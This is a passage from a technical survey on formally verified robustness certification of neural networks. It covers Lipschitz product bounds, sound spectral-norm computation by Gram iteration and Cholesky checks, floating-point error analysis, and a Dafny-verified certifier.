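where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error that layer $i$ introduces and $K_j$ is the factor by which layer $j$ can enlarge an incoming error. Their Lean theorem for this step is that $\varepsilon_1 K + \varepsilon_2 \le (\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)K$ whenever $K \ge 1$. It contains no layers, inputs or outputs, and amounts to $\varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon_2 K$. They call it the base case for two layers and leave the induction over $L$ layers informal.

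The missing induction is not difficult. Let $e_k$ be the error after layer $k$, let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the exact and approximate inputs to that layer, and let $f_k$ and $\tilde f_k$ be the exact and compressed layers. By the triangle inequality,

$$e_k \;\le\; \|\tilde f_k(\tilde z) - f_k(\tilde z)\| + \|f_k(\tilde z) - f_k(z)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon_k + K_k\,e_{k-1},$$

and repeating this from the first layer to the last gives the sum. Lean could follow the same pattern as in `Net.lipschitz`. But the second inequality holds only if $K_k$ is a Lipschitz bound for $f_k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ must limit the layer's own error at the approximate input $\tilde z$.

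In the experiments, $K_k$ is instead the length of a layer's output divided by the length of its input. This ratio can be far below the Lipschitz constant. For example, the function $h \mapsto 10h - 9$ sends 1 to 1, a ratio of 1, but multiplies every error by 10. Basu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call the resulting figures an empirical diagnostic, not a worst-case guarantee. The products of their measured ratios stay below 530 for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but even a complete induction would not make these products Lipschitz bounds.

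### TorchLean: interval bounds, linear bounds and derivatives

TorchLean is a framework for defining, training and verifying neural networks in Lean. It translates a model into a graph of elementary operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and the verification tools work on that same graph. This is meant to avoid proving a property of one version of a model and then running another. George and colleagues do not list a Lipschitz theorem among their contributions, and LeanDojo's *TorchLean* documentation does not include one. The framework's robustness results come from interval and linear bounds.

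Interval arithmetic is sound if each operation's output range contains every result the operation can produce from values in its input ranges. Soundness for the whole graph follows by induction over its nodes, much as the product bound follows by induction over layers. TorchLean also implements CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation.

These tools bound the outputs on one region at a time. George and colleagues applied them to a linear classifier for 8-by-8 images of digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.02. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318. The certified region is a box, so the result also covers every change of Euclidean length up to 0.02. On a harder set of 30 problems with fully connected digit networks, intervals alone verified none and linear bounds verified 6. An external program produced candidate proofs for 13, but these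 count as verified only once Lean has checked them.

TorchLean has part of what a Lipschitz proof using the Jacobian would need. George and colleagues prove that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, returns $J(x)^{\mathsf T} v$ for an input $x$ and a vector $v$ of output weights, provided every operation in the graph has a correct derivative rule. LeanDojo's documentation lists proofs of these rules over the real numbers for nearly all built-in operations. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so separate theorems state which value the software uses there. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the companion code to a forthcoming book on verified deep learning, also contains machine-checked proofs that the backward pass multiplies by the transposed Jacobian.

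Going from correct gradients to a Lipschitz bound would require enclosing the gradient over a whole convex region, bounding its norm, and applying Mathlib's mean value lemma. TorchLean already computes bounds on some derivatives over regions, for controllers and for networks that solve differential equations. Combining these pieces could give a formally proved local Lipschitz bound for a network with smooth activations. For a ReLU network, the proof would also need the argument with right derivatives.

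## Computing a spectral norm that is never too small

To turn the product bound into a number, a program needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix. Singular values are square roots of eigenvalues, so they are usually irrational even when every weight is a whole number. The matrix in the worked example, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, has spectral norm $\sqrt{45}$. Most matrices of size five by five or larger have no formula for their singular values in terms of roots. Programs therefore approximate the norm, and a certifier needs an approximation that never falls below the true value.

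### Power iteration approaches from below

Power iteration, the usual method, starts with a vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $W^{\mathsf T}Wv$, rescaled to length 1. After each round, the estimate of the spectral norm is $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$. Multiplying by $W^{\mathsf T}W$ scales the component of $v$ along the singular direction $e_i$ by $s_i^2$. This factor is largest for $e_1$, so $v$ turns towards $e_1$ and the estimate approaches $s_1$.

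For the example matrix $A$ and the starting vector $(1,0)$, the estimates are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, while the true norm is 6.7082. They are all too small because each is the factor by which $A$ stretches one particular vector, and the norm is the largest such factor. More rounds reduce the error but never turn the estimate into an upper bound.

Power iteration can miss the largest singular value if it starts from a bad vector. $A^{\mathsf T}A$ maps $(1,-1)$ to $(5,-5)$, which points in the same direction, so power iteration from $(1,-1)$ stays at $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$, the smaller singular value. A random start almost never hits such a direction exactly, but a start close to one can make the iteration stop too early. From $(1,-0.999)$ the first two estimates are 2.23607 and 2.23625, so a program that stops when two successive estimates agree to three decimals would return 2.236, a third of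 the true norm.

A further test of the result doesn't settle the matter. Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values*, notes that for a unit vector $v$ and an estimate $\lambda$, some singular value of $W$ lies within

$$\sqrt{\|W^{\mathsf T}Wv - \lambda^2 v\|}$$

of $\lambda$. In the example with $(1,-1)$ this distance is zero, so $\sqrt5$ is certainly a singular value of $A$, but the test cannot show that it is the largest.

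Tobler and colleagues consider power iteration adequate for training, where a slightly low norm does little harm. They rejected it for certification because it approaches the true norm from below and its result depends on the starting vector. Both problems are separate from the faulty normalisation step in Leino and colleagues' version.

### Closed formulas

Two simple formulas always give upper bounds on the spectral norm. One is the Frobenius norm, which is 7.071 for $A$. The other is the square root of the product of the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values. For $A$, the column sums are 7 and 5 and the row sums are 3 and 9, so this bound is $\sqrt{7 \cdot 9} \approx 7.937$.

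To see why the second formula is valid, let $v$ be an eigenvector of $G = W^{\mathsf T}W$ with the largest eigenvalue $s_1^2$, and let $v_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Then

$$s_1^2\,|v_i| = \Big|\sum_j G_{ij}v_j\Big| \le |v_i| \sum_j |G_{ij}|,$$

so $s_1^2$ is at most the largest row sum of $G$. That row sum is in turn at most the largest row sum of $W^{\mathsf T}$ times the largest row sum of $W$, and the rows of $W^{\mathsf T}$ are the columns of $W$.

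As Rump notes, the second formula, like the Frobenius norm, can be too large by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$ for an $n \times n$ matrix, which is about 11 for a square layer with 128 units. Real layers come close to this worst case. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined networks with five to twelve hidden layers, most of them 128 to 512 units wide. The closed formulas overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, these errors made the product bound $10^4$ to $10^{10}$ times larger, which would have left no certificates.

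Matrices without negative entries allow a much better bound, which Rump uses for auxiliary calculations. If $B$ is such a matrix, then for every vector $x$ with positive entries

$$\|B\|^2 \le \max_i \frac{(B^{\mathsf T}Bx)_i}{x_i}.$$

$A$ has no negative entries, and $x = (1,1)$ gives exactly 45. Choosing a good $x$ with a few rounds of power iteration is safe here, because the inequality holds for any choice. Weight matrices do contain negative entries. Replacing every entry with its absolute value never lowers the norm, so the resulting bound is valid, but it can raise the norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

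### Gram iteration

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, found a way to tighten the Frobenius bound without losing its safety. The method rests on two facts, which hold for every matrix $X$:

$$\|X^{\mathsf T}X\| = \|X\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|X\| \le \|X\|_F.$$

Start with $M_0 = M$ and let $M_{k+1} = M_k^{\mathsf T}M_k$. By the equation on the left, each step squares the spectral norm, so after $n$ steps $\|M_n\| = \|M\|^{2^n}$. Bounding $\|M_n\|$ by its Frobenius norm and taking $n$ square roots gives

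$$\|M\| \;\le\; \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

This holds for every $n$, so a program can stop at any point and still have an upper bound.

| Steps | Matrix $M_n$ for the example | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ | 7.071 |
| 1 | rows $(25, 20)$ and $(20, 25)$ | 6.729 |
| 2 | rows $(1025, 1000)$ and $(1000, 1025)$ | 6.7083 |

A third step brings the bound to within about 0.00000001 of $\sqrt{45}$. The method converges this fast because squaring pulls the singular values apart. The singular values of $M_n$ are $s_i^{2^n}$, so the bound equals

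$$\Big(\sum_i s_i^{\,2^{n+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{n+1}},$$

and the largest term soon dominates the sum. Even if all $r$ non-zero singular values are equal, the bound is too large only by a factor of $r^{1/2^{n+1}}$. For $r = 512$ this factor is 22.6 before the first step, but after twelve steps the bound is less than 0.08 percent too large. The result depends on no random starting vector, so it is the same on every run.

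In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration agreed with a reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation, however, because it multiplies two matrices, whereas a power step does two matrix-vector multiplications. For a 512 by 512 matrix, 12 Gram steps take more multiplications than 2,000 power steps, although graphics processors handle large matrix products very efficiently.

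Delattre and colleagues designed the method for convolutional layers, whose full matrices are far too large to multiply. If a convolution treats opposite edges of the image as joined, a Fourier transform splits its matrix into many small independent blocks, one for each spatial frequency. Each block has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest of the blocks' spectral norms, so the program runs Gram iteration on all the blocks in parallel and takes the largest bound.

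Most image networks pad the border with zeros instead, so the splitting is no longer exact. But a zero-padded convolution is part of an edge-joined convolution on a slightly larger image, so a bound for the larger convolution also holds for the zero-padded one.

### Keeping it sound in exact arithmetic

The inequalities of Gram iteration hold in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding can make a program return a value slightly below the true norm, even after it has converged to fifteen digits. Tobler and colleagues avoid rounding by using Dafny's real numbers, which compile to fractions whose numerators and denominators are integers of any size.

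Exact fractions bring a problem of their own, because the number of digits roughly doubles with each step. After twelve steps on the small matrix $A$, every entry would have 3,386 digits. Tobler and colleagues therefore divide each new matrix by an upper bound $r$ on its Frobenius norm, which keeps the entries below 1, and cut them off after 16 decimal places. Let $M_{k+1}$ be the shortened matrix and $E$ the part cut off. Then $M_k^{\mathsf T}M_k = r\,(M_{k+1} + E)$, and by the triangle inequality

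$$\|M_k\| = \sqrt{\|M_k^{\mathsf T}M_k\|} \;\le\; \sqrt{r\,\big(\|M_{k+1}\| + \|E\|\big)}.$$

At each step, the program stores $r$ and an upper bound $e$ on the Frobenius norm of $E$. It then bounds the spectral norm of the last matrix by its Frobenius norm and works backwards through the stored pairs, applying this inequality once for each step.

A run on $A$ with two decimal places instead of 16 shows what the error term does. Each matrix involved is symmetric with equal diagonal entries, so two numbers describe it.

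| Step | Gram matrix (diagonal, off-diagonal) | Divisor $r$ | After dividing and cutting off | Error bound $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 20 | 45.28 | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.4961, 0.484 | 0.9802 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.0102 |

The last matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most 0.9901. Working backwards gives

$$\sqrt{0.9802\,(0.9901 + 0.0102)} \le 0.9902, \qquad \sqrt{45.28\,(0.9902 + 0.0039)} \le 6.710,$$

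which is just above the true norm of 6.708. Without the two error terms the same calculation would give 6.679, and the result would no longer be a bound.

The square roots need care too, since the square root of a fraction is usually irrational. Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, an ancient procedure for square roots. To approximate $\sqrt x$, it starts with a number $r$ that is certainly large enough ($x$ itself, or 1 if $x$ is below 1) and repeatedly replaces it with the average of $r$ and $x/r$. The average never falls below $\sqrt x$, because

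$$\Big(\frac{r + x/r}{2}\Big)^2 - x = \Big(\frac{r - x/r}{2}\Big)^2 \ge 0.$$

For $x = 45$ the values are 45, 23, 12.478, 8.042, 6.819, 6.7091 and 6.7082. Each is an upper bound on $\sqrt{45}$, so the stopping rule affects only precision. In Dafny the inequality $r \ge \sqrt x$ is the loop invariant, and the verifier only has to show that averaging preserves it.

The program stops when a round lowers $r$ by no more than $10^{-11}$. Because this threshold is absolute, the bound is loose for very small numbers. In a toy network by Tobler and colleagues with weights near $10^{-38}$, the true margin constant was about $2.4 \times 10^{-38}$, and the program returned a valid but far larger bound of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$. This is roughly the starting value of 1 halved 37 times.

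Exact arithmetic is slow. Using eleven Gram steps, Tobler and colleagues' program took 17 minutes on a laptop to compute the bounds for a network that recognises handwritten digits. It took 19 hours to run twelve steps for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. That network's first layer has 3,072 inputs, so from the second step on the program multiplies 3,072 × 3,072 matrices. Each product takes about 14.5 billion multiplications of fractions, even though the code computes each symmetric pair of entries only once.

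### Gram iteration in float64

Murray keeps this scheme but lets the processor compute the large products in float64, the standard 64-bit floating-point format, and adds the possible rounding error to the tracked error term. A float64 number has 53 significant binary digits, so rounding changes the exact result of each operation by at most a fraction $u = 2^{-53}$, about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$, apart from a tiny absolute error when the result is extremely close to zero.

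Every entry of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ is the dot product of two columns of $X$. In a dot product of length $p$, each term goes through at most $p$ roundings, one for the multiplication and the rest for the additions. The computed value therefore differs from the exact one by at most

$$\gamma_p \sum_i |a_i b_i| + \tau_p, \qquad \gamma_p = (1+u)^p - 1,$$

where $\tau_p$ collects the absolute errors near zero. With $p = 3072$, $\gamma_p$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{-13}$.

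Murray's error lemma turns this into a bound for the whole matrix. Suppose that $X$ has $p$ rows and $q$ columns and that every entry of the computed product $\tilde N$ is finite. Then

$$\|\tilde N - X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F \;\le\; \gamma_p\,\|X\|_F^2 + \tau_p\,q.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the relative part of the error in entry $(i,j)$ is at most $\gamma_p\,\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are columns of $X$. The squares of these bounds sum to $\gamma_p^2\big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\big)^2$ over all $i$ and $j$, so the relative parts have Frobenius norm at most $\gamma_p\,\|X\|_F^2$. The absolute part is at most $\tau_p$ in each of the $q^2$ entries, so it adds at most $\tau_p\,q$ to the Frobenius norm of the error.

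The program also computes Frobenius norms in float64. If $\sigma$ is the computed sum of squares of a matrix with $m$ entries, the dot-product bound gives $\|X\|_F^2 - \sigma \le \gamma_m\|X\|_F^2 + \tau_m$, and therefore

$$\|X\|_F^2 \le \frac{\sigma + \tau_m}{1 - \gamma_m}.$$

The square root of the right-hand side, rounded up, is a safe upper bound. For a matrix with nine million entries, the correction is about one part in a billion. Computing $(1+u)^m$ exactly for such a large $m$ would take too long, so Murray replaces $\gamma_m$ with the slightly larger $mu/(1-mu)$.

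With these pieces, the algorithm for a weight matrix $M$ and $n$ steps is as follows.

```text
X ← M
for k = 1, ..., n:
    N   ← XᵀX in float64; refuse if an entry is not finite
    c_k ← upper bound on the Frobenius norm of N
    ξ_k ← error bound from the lemma, for this X
    X   ← N / c_k, rounded to float64
    t_k ← upper bound on the error of that rounding
    δ_k ← t_k + ξ_k / c_k
s ← upper bound on the Frobenius norm of X
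for k = n, ..., 1:
    s ← rounded-up square root of c_k · (s + δ_k)
return s
```

The backward loop has the same form as in the exact version, but $\delta_k$ now covers two errors, the product error $\xi_k$ and the error $t_k$. The program divides $\xi_k$ by $c_k$ because the product error arises before the rescaling, while $t_k$ arises after it. An error from step $k$ passes through $k$ square roots in the backward loop, and each root roughly halves its relative size, so errors from later steps hardly affect the result. The program uses exact fractions for everything except the products and the sums of squares.

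Murray proved in Rocq that the returned number is at least the spectral norm if the runtime checks pass, taking standard facts about that norm as axioms. If a check fails, the program issues no certificate. The Rocq proof covers the algorithm, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier, which Murray tested against the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

The norm computation for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, down from 19 hours. On the three image networks, the results agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to within a relative difference of $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$. Murray reports that float64 alone reduced the time to minutes, and using the transpose reduced it to seconds. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so Murray starts with whichever of $M^{\mathsf T}M$ and $MM^{\mathsf T}$ is smaller. The first CIFAR-10 layer has 512 outputs and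 3,072 inputs, so this replaces matrices of size 3,072 with matrices of size 512, and each later product needs 216 times fewer multiplications. Choosing the smaller product would also speed up the exact version.

On networks with five hidden layers, the running time grew about fourfold with each doubling of the width, from 2.8 seconds at 128 units to 192 seconds at 1,024. The work of multiplying matrices grows eightfold per doubling, so the bookkeeping in exact fractions probably takes most of the time.

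The error lemma assumes that the processor computes ordinary dot products with correct rounding. Fast software libraries add the terms in whatever order suits the hardware. The textbook bound holds for every order, but the Rocq proof covers only sequential addition. A multiplication routine that used lower precision would invalidate the result, and testing may not reveal the problem.

In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five best entries in a public competition for a related operation, fast matrix factorisation on graphics processors. Some participants had built their code with AI agents. All five entries had passed the competition's accuracy tests. On 1,050 new test cases from the same generator, each failed at least three times, and the winner, 107 times faster than the baseline, failed 155 times. The baseline,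 which calls NVIDIA's own routine, passed every test.

### Checking a guess instead

Gram iteration computes an upper bound from scratch. Alternatively, an untrusted program can propose a number $c$, and a trusted one checks that the spectral norm is no larger. For every vector $x$,

$$x^{\mathsf T}\big(c^2 I - M^{\mathsf T}M\big)\,x = c^2\|x\|^2 - \|Mx\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is non-negative for all $x$ exactly when $\|M\| \le c$. The matrix in brackets is then called positive semidefinite. It is called positive definite if the right-hand side is positive for every non-zero $x$. This argument uses only the definition of the spectral norm, while Gram iteration also requires the identity $\|X^{\mathsf T}X\| = \|X\|^2$.

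For $A$ and $c^2 = 46$, the matrix to check is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 21 & -20 \\ -20 & 21 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its top-left entry and its determinant, $441 - 400 = 41$, are both positive, which proves that this symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive definite. So $\|A\| \le \sqrt{46} \approx 6.782$. With $c^2 = 44$, the diagonal entries are 19 and the determinant is −39, so the check correctly fails, because $\sqrt{44}$ is less than $\|A\|$.

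Larger matrices need a systematic method, and the standard one is Cholesky decomposition. It looks for a triangular matrix $R$ with $R^{\mathsf T}R$ equal to the given matrix. If it succeeds, the expression to be checked equals $\|Rx\|^2$, which cannot be negative. In the example this amounts to completing the square:

$$21x_1^2 - 40x_1x_2 + 21x_2^2 = 21\Big(x_1 - \tfrac{20}{21}x_2\Big)^2 + \tfrac{41}{21}\,x_2^2.$$

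In floating-point arithmetic, $R^{\mathsf T}R$ only approximates the given matrix. Subtracting a small multiple of the identity before the decomposition compensates for this. If the decomposition of the reduced matrix then finishes without taking the square root of a negative number or dividing by zero, the original matrix is positive definite, because the amount subtracted is larger than any possible effect of rounding error.

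Rump used this test to build a fast method for bounding spectral norms. The program makes a guess with a few rounds of power iteration and enlarges it by one part in a million. It then computes an enclosure of $M^{\mathsf T}M$ with interval arithmetic, forms the matrix to be checked, and runs the Cholesky test. A guess that is too low can't produce a false bound. If power iteration got stuck at 2.236 for the matrix $A$, for example, the check would fail. A failed check doesn't show whether the guess is a valid bound, so the program then has to try a larger one.

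Rump compared the Cholesky method with methods that start from a complete approximate singular value decomposition. These compute matrices $U$ and $V$ that are almost orthogonal, so $U^{\mathsf T}MV$ is almost diagonal, and then bound the effect of the deviations. This requires the norms of several error matrices, but their entries are so small that a crude closed formula is good enough. The resulting bounds are accurate to about 13 digits, compared with six for the Cholesky method. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, they took 5 to 11 times as long as Matlab's unverified norm function, while the Cholesky method took 1.14 times as long. Six digits are enough for a product bound, since errors of one part in a million in each of ten layers add up to one part in 100,000.

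The check can also use only integers. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026), which concerns a nonlinear equation on a square grid, tests in this way whether a symmetric integer matrix $S$ is positive definite. A floating-point Cholesky calculation supplies a triangular integer matrix $B$ with no zeros on its diagonal. The checker computes $C = BSB^{\mathsf T}$ exactly and tests whether each diagonal entry of $C$ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If every row passes, $C$ is positive definite because it is symmetric, and $S$ is positive definite too because $B$ is invertible.

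If $B$ were exactly the inverse of a Cholesky factor, $C$ would be the identity matrix, so a good approximation passes the test easily, while a bad one fails harmlessly. The two-by-two matrix above passes even without a $B$, since 21 exceeds 20. The method would also suit network weights, because floating-point numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so multiplying them all by a large enough power of two makes them whole numbers.

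### Positive definiteness in a proof assistant

Rump proved the floating-point Cholesky test on paper. Roux (2016), in *Formal Proofs of Rounding Error Bounds*, proved it in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2019), in *Primitive Floats in Coq*, state the theorem for a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix $S$. Under mild conditions, $S$ is positive definite if the floating-point decomposition succeeds on $S - \alpha I$, where

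$$\alpha = \frac{(n+1)\,u}{1 - 2(n+1)\,u}\,\mathrm{tr}(S) + 4n\Big(2(n+1) + \max_i S_{ii}\Big)\eta.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\eta = 2^{-1075}$ accounts for rounding near zero. For a norm check on a 400 by 400 matrix, the trace of $c^2I - M^{\mathsf T}M$ is at most $400c^2$, so the safety margin $\alpha$ is less than $2 \times 10^{-11}c^2$ and barely loosens the bound.

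To use the theorem inside a proof, Coq has to carry out the decomposition itself. Coq used to emulate floating-point numbers with pairs of integers, until Bertholon and colleagues modified it to use the processor's floating-point operations. On random positive definite matrices of size 400, the time for a complete proof fell from 70 to 3.2 seconds with one of Coq's two fast evaluation methods, and from 13.6 to 1.1 seconds with the other. Much of the remaining time went into handling the lists in which their code stores matrices. The faster proofs require more trust, because they depend on axioms stating that the processor follows the floating-point standard, which Coq's command for listing axioms shows.

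The check yields a theorem inside the proof assistant, so the user can combine the number with a general theorem such as the product bound. The same check would also work on the larger matrices that LipSDP produces, where Gram iteration cannot replace it.

The general theorem and the rounding analysis are currently in different places. Mathlib has almost everything needed for the product bound but very little on numerical error. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas and found 13 on finite precision, conditioning, stability or the convergence of numerical methods, none about matrices. They found no entry on rounding errors in linear algebra in Isabelle's main archive. Rocq users have more to build on, including LAProof, the library of rounding-error proofs that Murray used. Fountoulakis and colleagues are now developing a Lean library that already contains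 selected results from every chapter of Higham's standard textbook on numerical accuracy, the source of Murray's error model.

Rump applied the verified norm bounds to differential equations. Bertholon and colleagues tested the Coq check on random matrices and mention proofs of polynomial inequalities as an application. For neural networks, Tobler and colleagues and Murray both chose Gram iteration. A Coq certificate looks feasible for a network the size of the CIFAR-10 network. With Murray's transpose trick, the largest matrix to check for that network has 512 rows, so the Cholesky test should take only about twice as long as at size 400. The proof would also have to cover the rounding error in $MM^{\mathsf T}$, for instance with Murray's lemma. Forming that product for the first layer takes about 18 times as many multiplications as the Cholesky decomposition, so the whole check would probably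 take a minute or two.

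## A robustness certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues combined verified norm bounds with the margin test to build a certifier. Their Dafny program has two stages. The first runs once per network and computes a margin Lipschitz bound for every pair of classes. The second takes a vector of scores and a distance $\varepsilon$, and decides whether to certify the prediction. Dafny checks both stages against a formal definition of robustness, so the proof covers every step from the weight matrices to the decision.

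### Training a network to have a small bound

The product bound of an ordinary network is usually too large to certify anything. Tobler and colleagues therefore trained their networks with a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had introduced. It adds one output to the classifier, a score for an extra class $\bot$ that means "not certified". If the network predicts class $c$ at $x$, this score is

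$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{j \ne c}\,\big(F_j(x) + L_j\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L_j$ is the margin Lipschitz bound for $c$ over $j$. The predicted score $F_c(x)$ exceeds $F_\bot(x)$ exactly when every margin passes the test $m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon$. During training $\bot$ is never the right answer, so the usual loss penalises a prediction if it is wrong or if it fails the test. The bounds $L_j$ depend on the weights, so the optimiser reduces them while it fits the data.

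Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust if no two inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ get different classes, unless at least one of them gets $\bot$. Without this extra class, only a constant classifier could be globally robust, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. A network that uses $\varepsilon/2$ in the formula for $F_\bot$ is globally robust at $\varepsilon$. If neither input gets $\bot$, both are certified to have the same class as their midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of each, so they have the same class as each other.

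Using one global bound for all inputs looks wasteful, since local bounds are smaller. Leino and colleagues prove that it costs nothing in principle. Suppose some two-class network can certify every point of a finite sample with its local constants. Samples of different classes then lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the midpoint between two of them would have to belong to both classes. Let $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the nearest sample of each class, and let

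$$g(x) = \tfrac12\big(d_0(x) - d_1(x)\big).$$

Neither distance changes by more than $x$ moves, so 1 is a global Lipschitz bound for $g$. At a sample of class 1, $d_1$ is zero and $d_0$ is more than $2\varepsilon$, so $g$ is above $\varepsilon$. At a sample of class 0, $g$ is below $-\varepsilon$. The global bound therefore certifies every sample. Leino and colleagues use a slightly different function, built from the boundaries between the samples' nearest-neighbour regions. They caution that training may not find such a classifier, and that the computed bound may be too loose even where the true constant is small enough.

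Training made the bounds fairly tight in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, the product bound of the trained network was 15.8, and a search for steep slopes found a slope of 11.0, so the bound was at most 1.44 times too large. The two figures were 2.3 and 1.9 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 12.5 and 5.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. The networks used the MinMax activation, which sorts its inputs in pairs and gave better results than ReLU.

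Leino and colleagues estimate the layer norms with power iteration. To save time, they keep the vector from one training step to the next and run only a few iterations per step. They acknowledge that the estimate may not be an upper bound during training, and run the iteration to convergence afterwards. Since power iteration approaches the norm from below, even the final estimate is not a proven upper bound. Tobler and colleagues keep the training method and replace the certifier.

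### The definition of robustness

After training, Tobler and colleagues discard $\bot$ and keep an ordinary ReLU network. In Dafny it is a list of matrices with matching sizes, and `ApplyNN(N, x)` is its output on the input `x`. Lightly simplified, the definition of robustness reads:

```dafny
ghost predicate Robust(x: Vector, y: Vector, eps: real, N: NeuralNet)
  requires IsInput(x, N) && ApplyNN(N, x) == y
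{
  forall u: Vector :: |u| == |x| && Distance(x, u) <= eps
    ==> ArgMax(ApplyNN(N, u)) == ArgMax(y)
}
```

`ArgMax` returns the position of the highest score, and `|u|` is the number of entries in `u`. The keyword `ghost` marks a definition that Dafny uses in proofs but does not compile. No program could evaluate this definition by trying every `u`, because there are infinitely many.

The exact square root and the exact operator norm are also ghost functions, which the specification defines by their properties. The compiled code computes only upper bounds on them, and its contracts require each bound to be at least the exact value.

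A third ghost definition, `IsMarginLipBound(N, r, i, k)`, states that $r$ is a margin Lipschitz bound for classes $k$ and $i$, valid for all pairs of inputs.

### The loop that multiplies the norms

The method that computes a margin bound takes the network, two classes and a list `s` of upper bounds on the layers' norms, which Gram iteration supplies. Without the conditions on sizes, it looks like this:

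```dafny
method GenLipschitzBound(N: NeuralNet, i: nat, k: nat, s: seq<real>)
    returns (r: real)
  requires forall j :: 0 <= j < |N| ==> s[j] >= OpNorm(N[j])
  ensures IsMarginLipBound(N, r, i, k)
{
  var n := |N| - 1;
  r := L2UpperBound(Minus(N[n][k], N[n][i]));
  while n > 0
    invariant r >= 0 && IsMarginLipBound(N[n..], r, i, k)
  {
    n := n - 1;
    r := s[n] * r;
  }
}
```

Layers are numbered from zero, so `n` starts at the last one. `r` starts as an upper bound on the length of the difference between two rows of the last matrix. The loop then goes backwards through the network, multiplying `r` by one layer's norm bound on each pass. In the earlier example, `r` starts just above $\sqrt2$, and the single pass multiplies it by an upper bound on $\|A\|$, so the result is slightly above $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.487$.

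`N[n..]` is the network formed by layer `n` and the layers after it. The invariant is that `r` is a margin bound for this network. When the loop ends, `n` is zero, so `N[n..]` is the whole network and the invariant implies the postcondition.

Proving the invariant in Dafny requires three lemmas. Two of them establish it before the first pass, when only the last layer is considered. `L2IsOpNormUpperBound` states that, for a matrix with a single row, any upper bound on the row's length is also an upper bound on the matrix's operator norm. Its proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the development assumes as an axiom. `OpNormIsMarginLipBound` states that, for a one-layer network, any upper bound on the norm of the row difference is a margin bound.

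The remaining lemma, `MarginRecursive`, shows that each pass preserves the invariant. If $r \ge 0$ is a margin bound for a network without its first layer, and $s$ is at least the norm of that layer, then $s \cdot r$ is a margin bound for the whole network. The condition $r \ge 0$ matters because multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it. This lemma is the chaining step of the product bound and corresponds to the induction step of `Net.lipschitz` in Lean.

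### The final check

The second stage compares each margin with its bound. Its code, without the loop invariant and the conditions on sizes, is as follows.

```dafny
method Certify(y: Vector, eps: real, L: seq<seq<real>>)
    returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok ==> forall x: Vector, N: NeuralNet ::
    IsInput(x, N) && ApplyNN(N, x) == y && AreLipBounds(N, L)
      ==> Robust(x, y, eps, N)
{
  var c := ArgMax(y);
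  for j := 0 to |y| {
    if j != c && L[j][c] * eps >= y[c] - y[j] { return false; }
  }
  return true;
}
```

`Certify` takes only the scores `y` and the table `L` of margin bounds, not the input or the network. Its postcondition therefore applies to every network for which `L` is valid and every input for which that network produces `y`. The user must supply the table for the network in use. The scores must also be the network's exact outputs, which they are not when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

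The contract restricts only when the certifier may answer "true", so a program that always returned "false" would also satisfy it. The proof shows that the certifier is sound, but experiments are needed to show that it certifies a useful share of inputs.

This comparison is easy to reverse by mistake. Tobler and colleagues do so in the text of their paper, where they require each margin to be less than its bound times $\varepsilon$. Their code uses the correct inequality, and Dafny would have rejected the reversed one.

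### Verifying the program instead of each network

Most earlier methods for verifying robustness analyze one network at a time, and usually one input at a time. They propagate a region of inputs through the network symbolically, so the work grows with the network and must be repeated for each new input. The Dafny proof instead treats the network as a variable, so its length does not depend on the network's size or weights. Each network then requires only ordinary computation, mainly the matrix products of Gram iteration.

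After that, the computation needed for each certificate depends only on the number of classes. For $n$ classes, `Certify` needs at most $n$ subtractions and $n$ multiplications, plus some comparisons. Tobler and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds per output, including the time to read and print text.

Murray later ran DeepPoly, a symbolic verifier that uses linear bound propagation, on the same three networks. It took 104 to 231 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. In its standard mode, Murray's own Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 6 milliseconds on a laptop, even though it does extra work to account for rounding.

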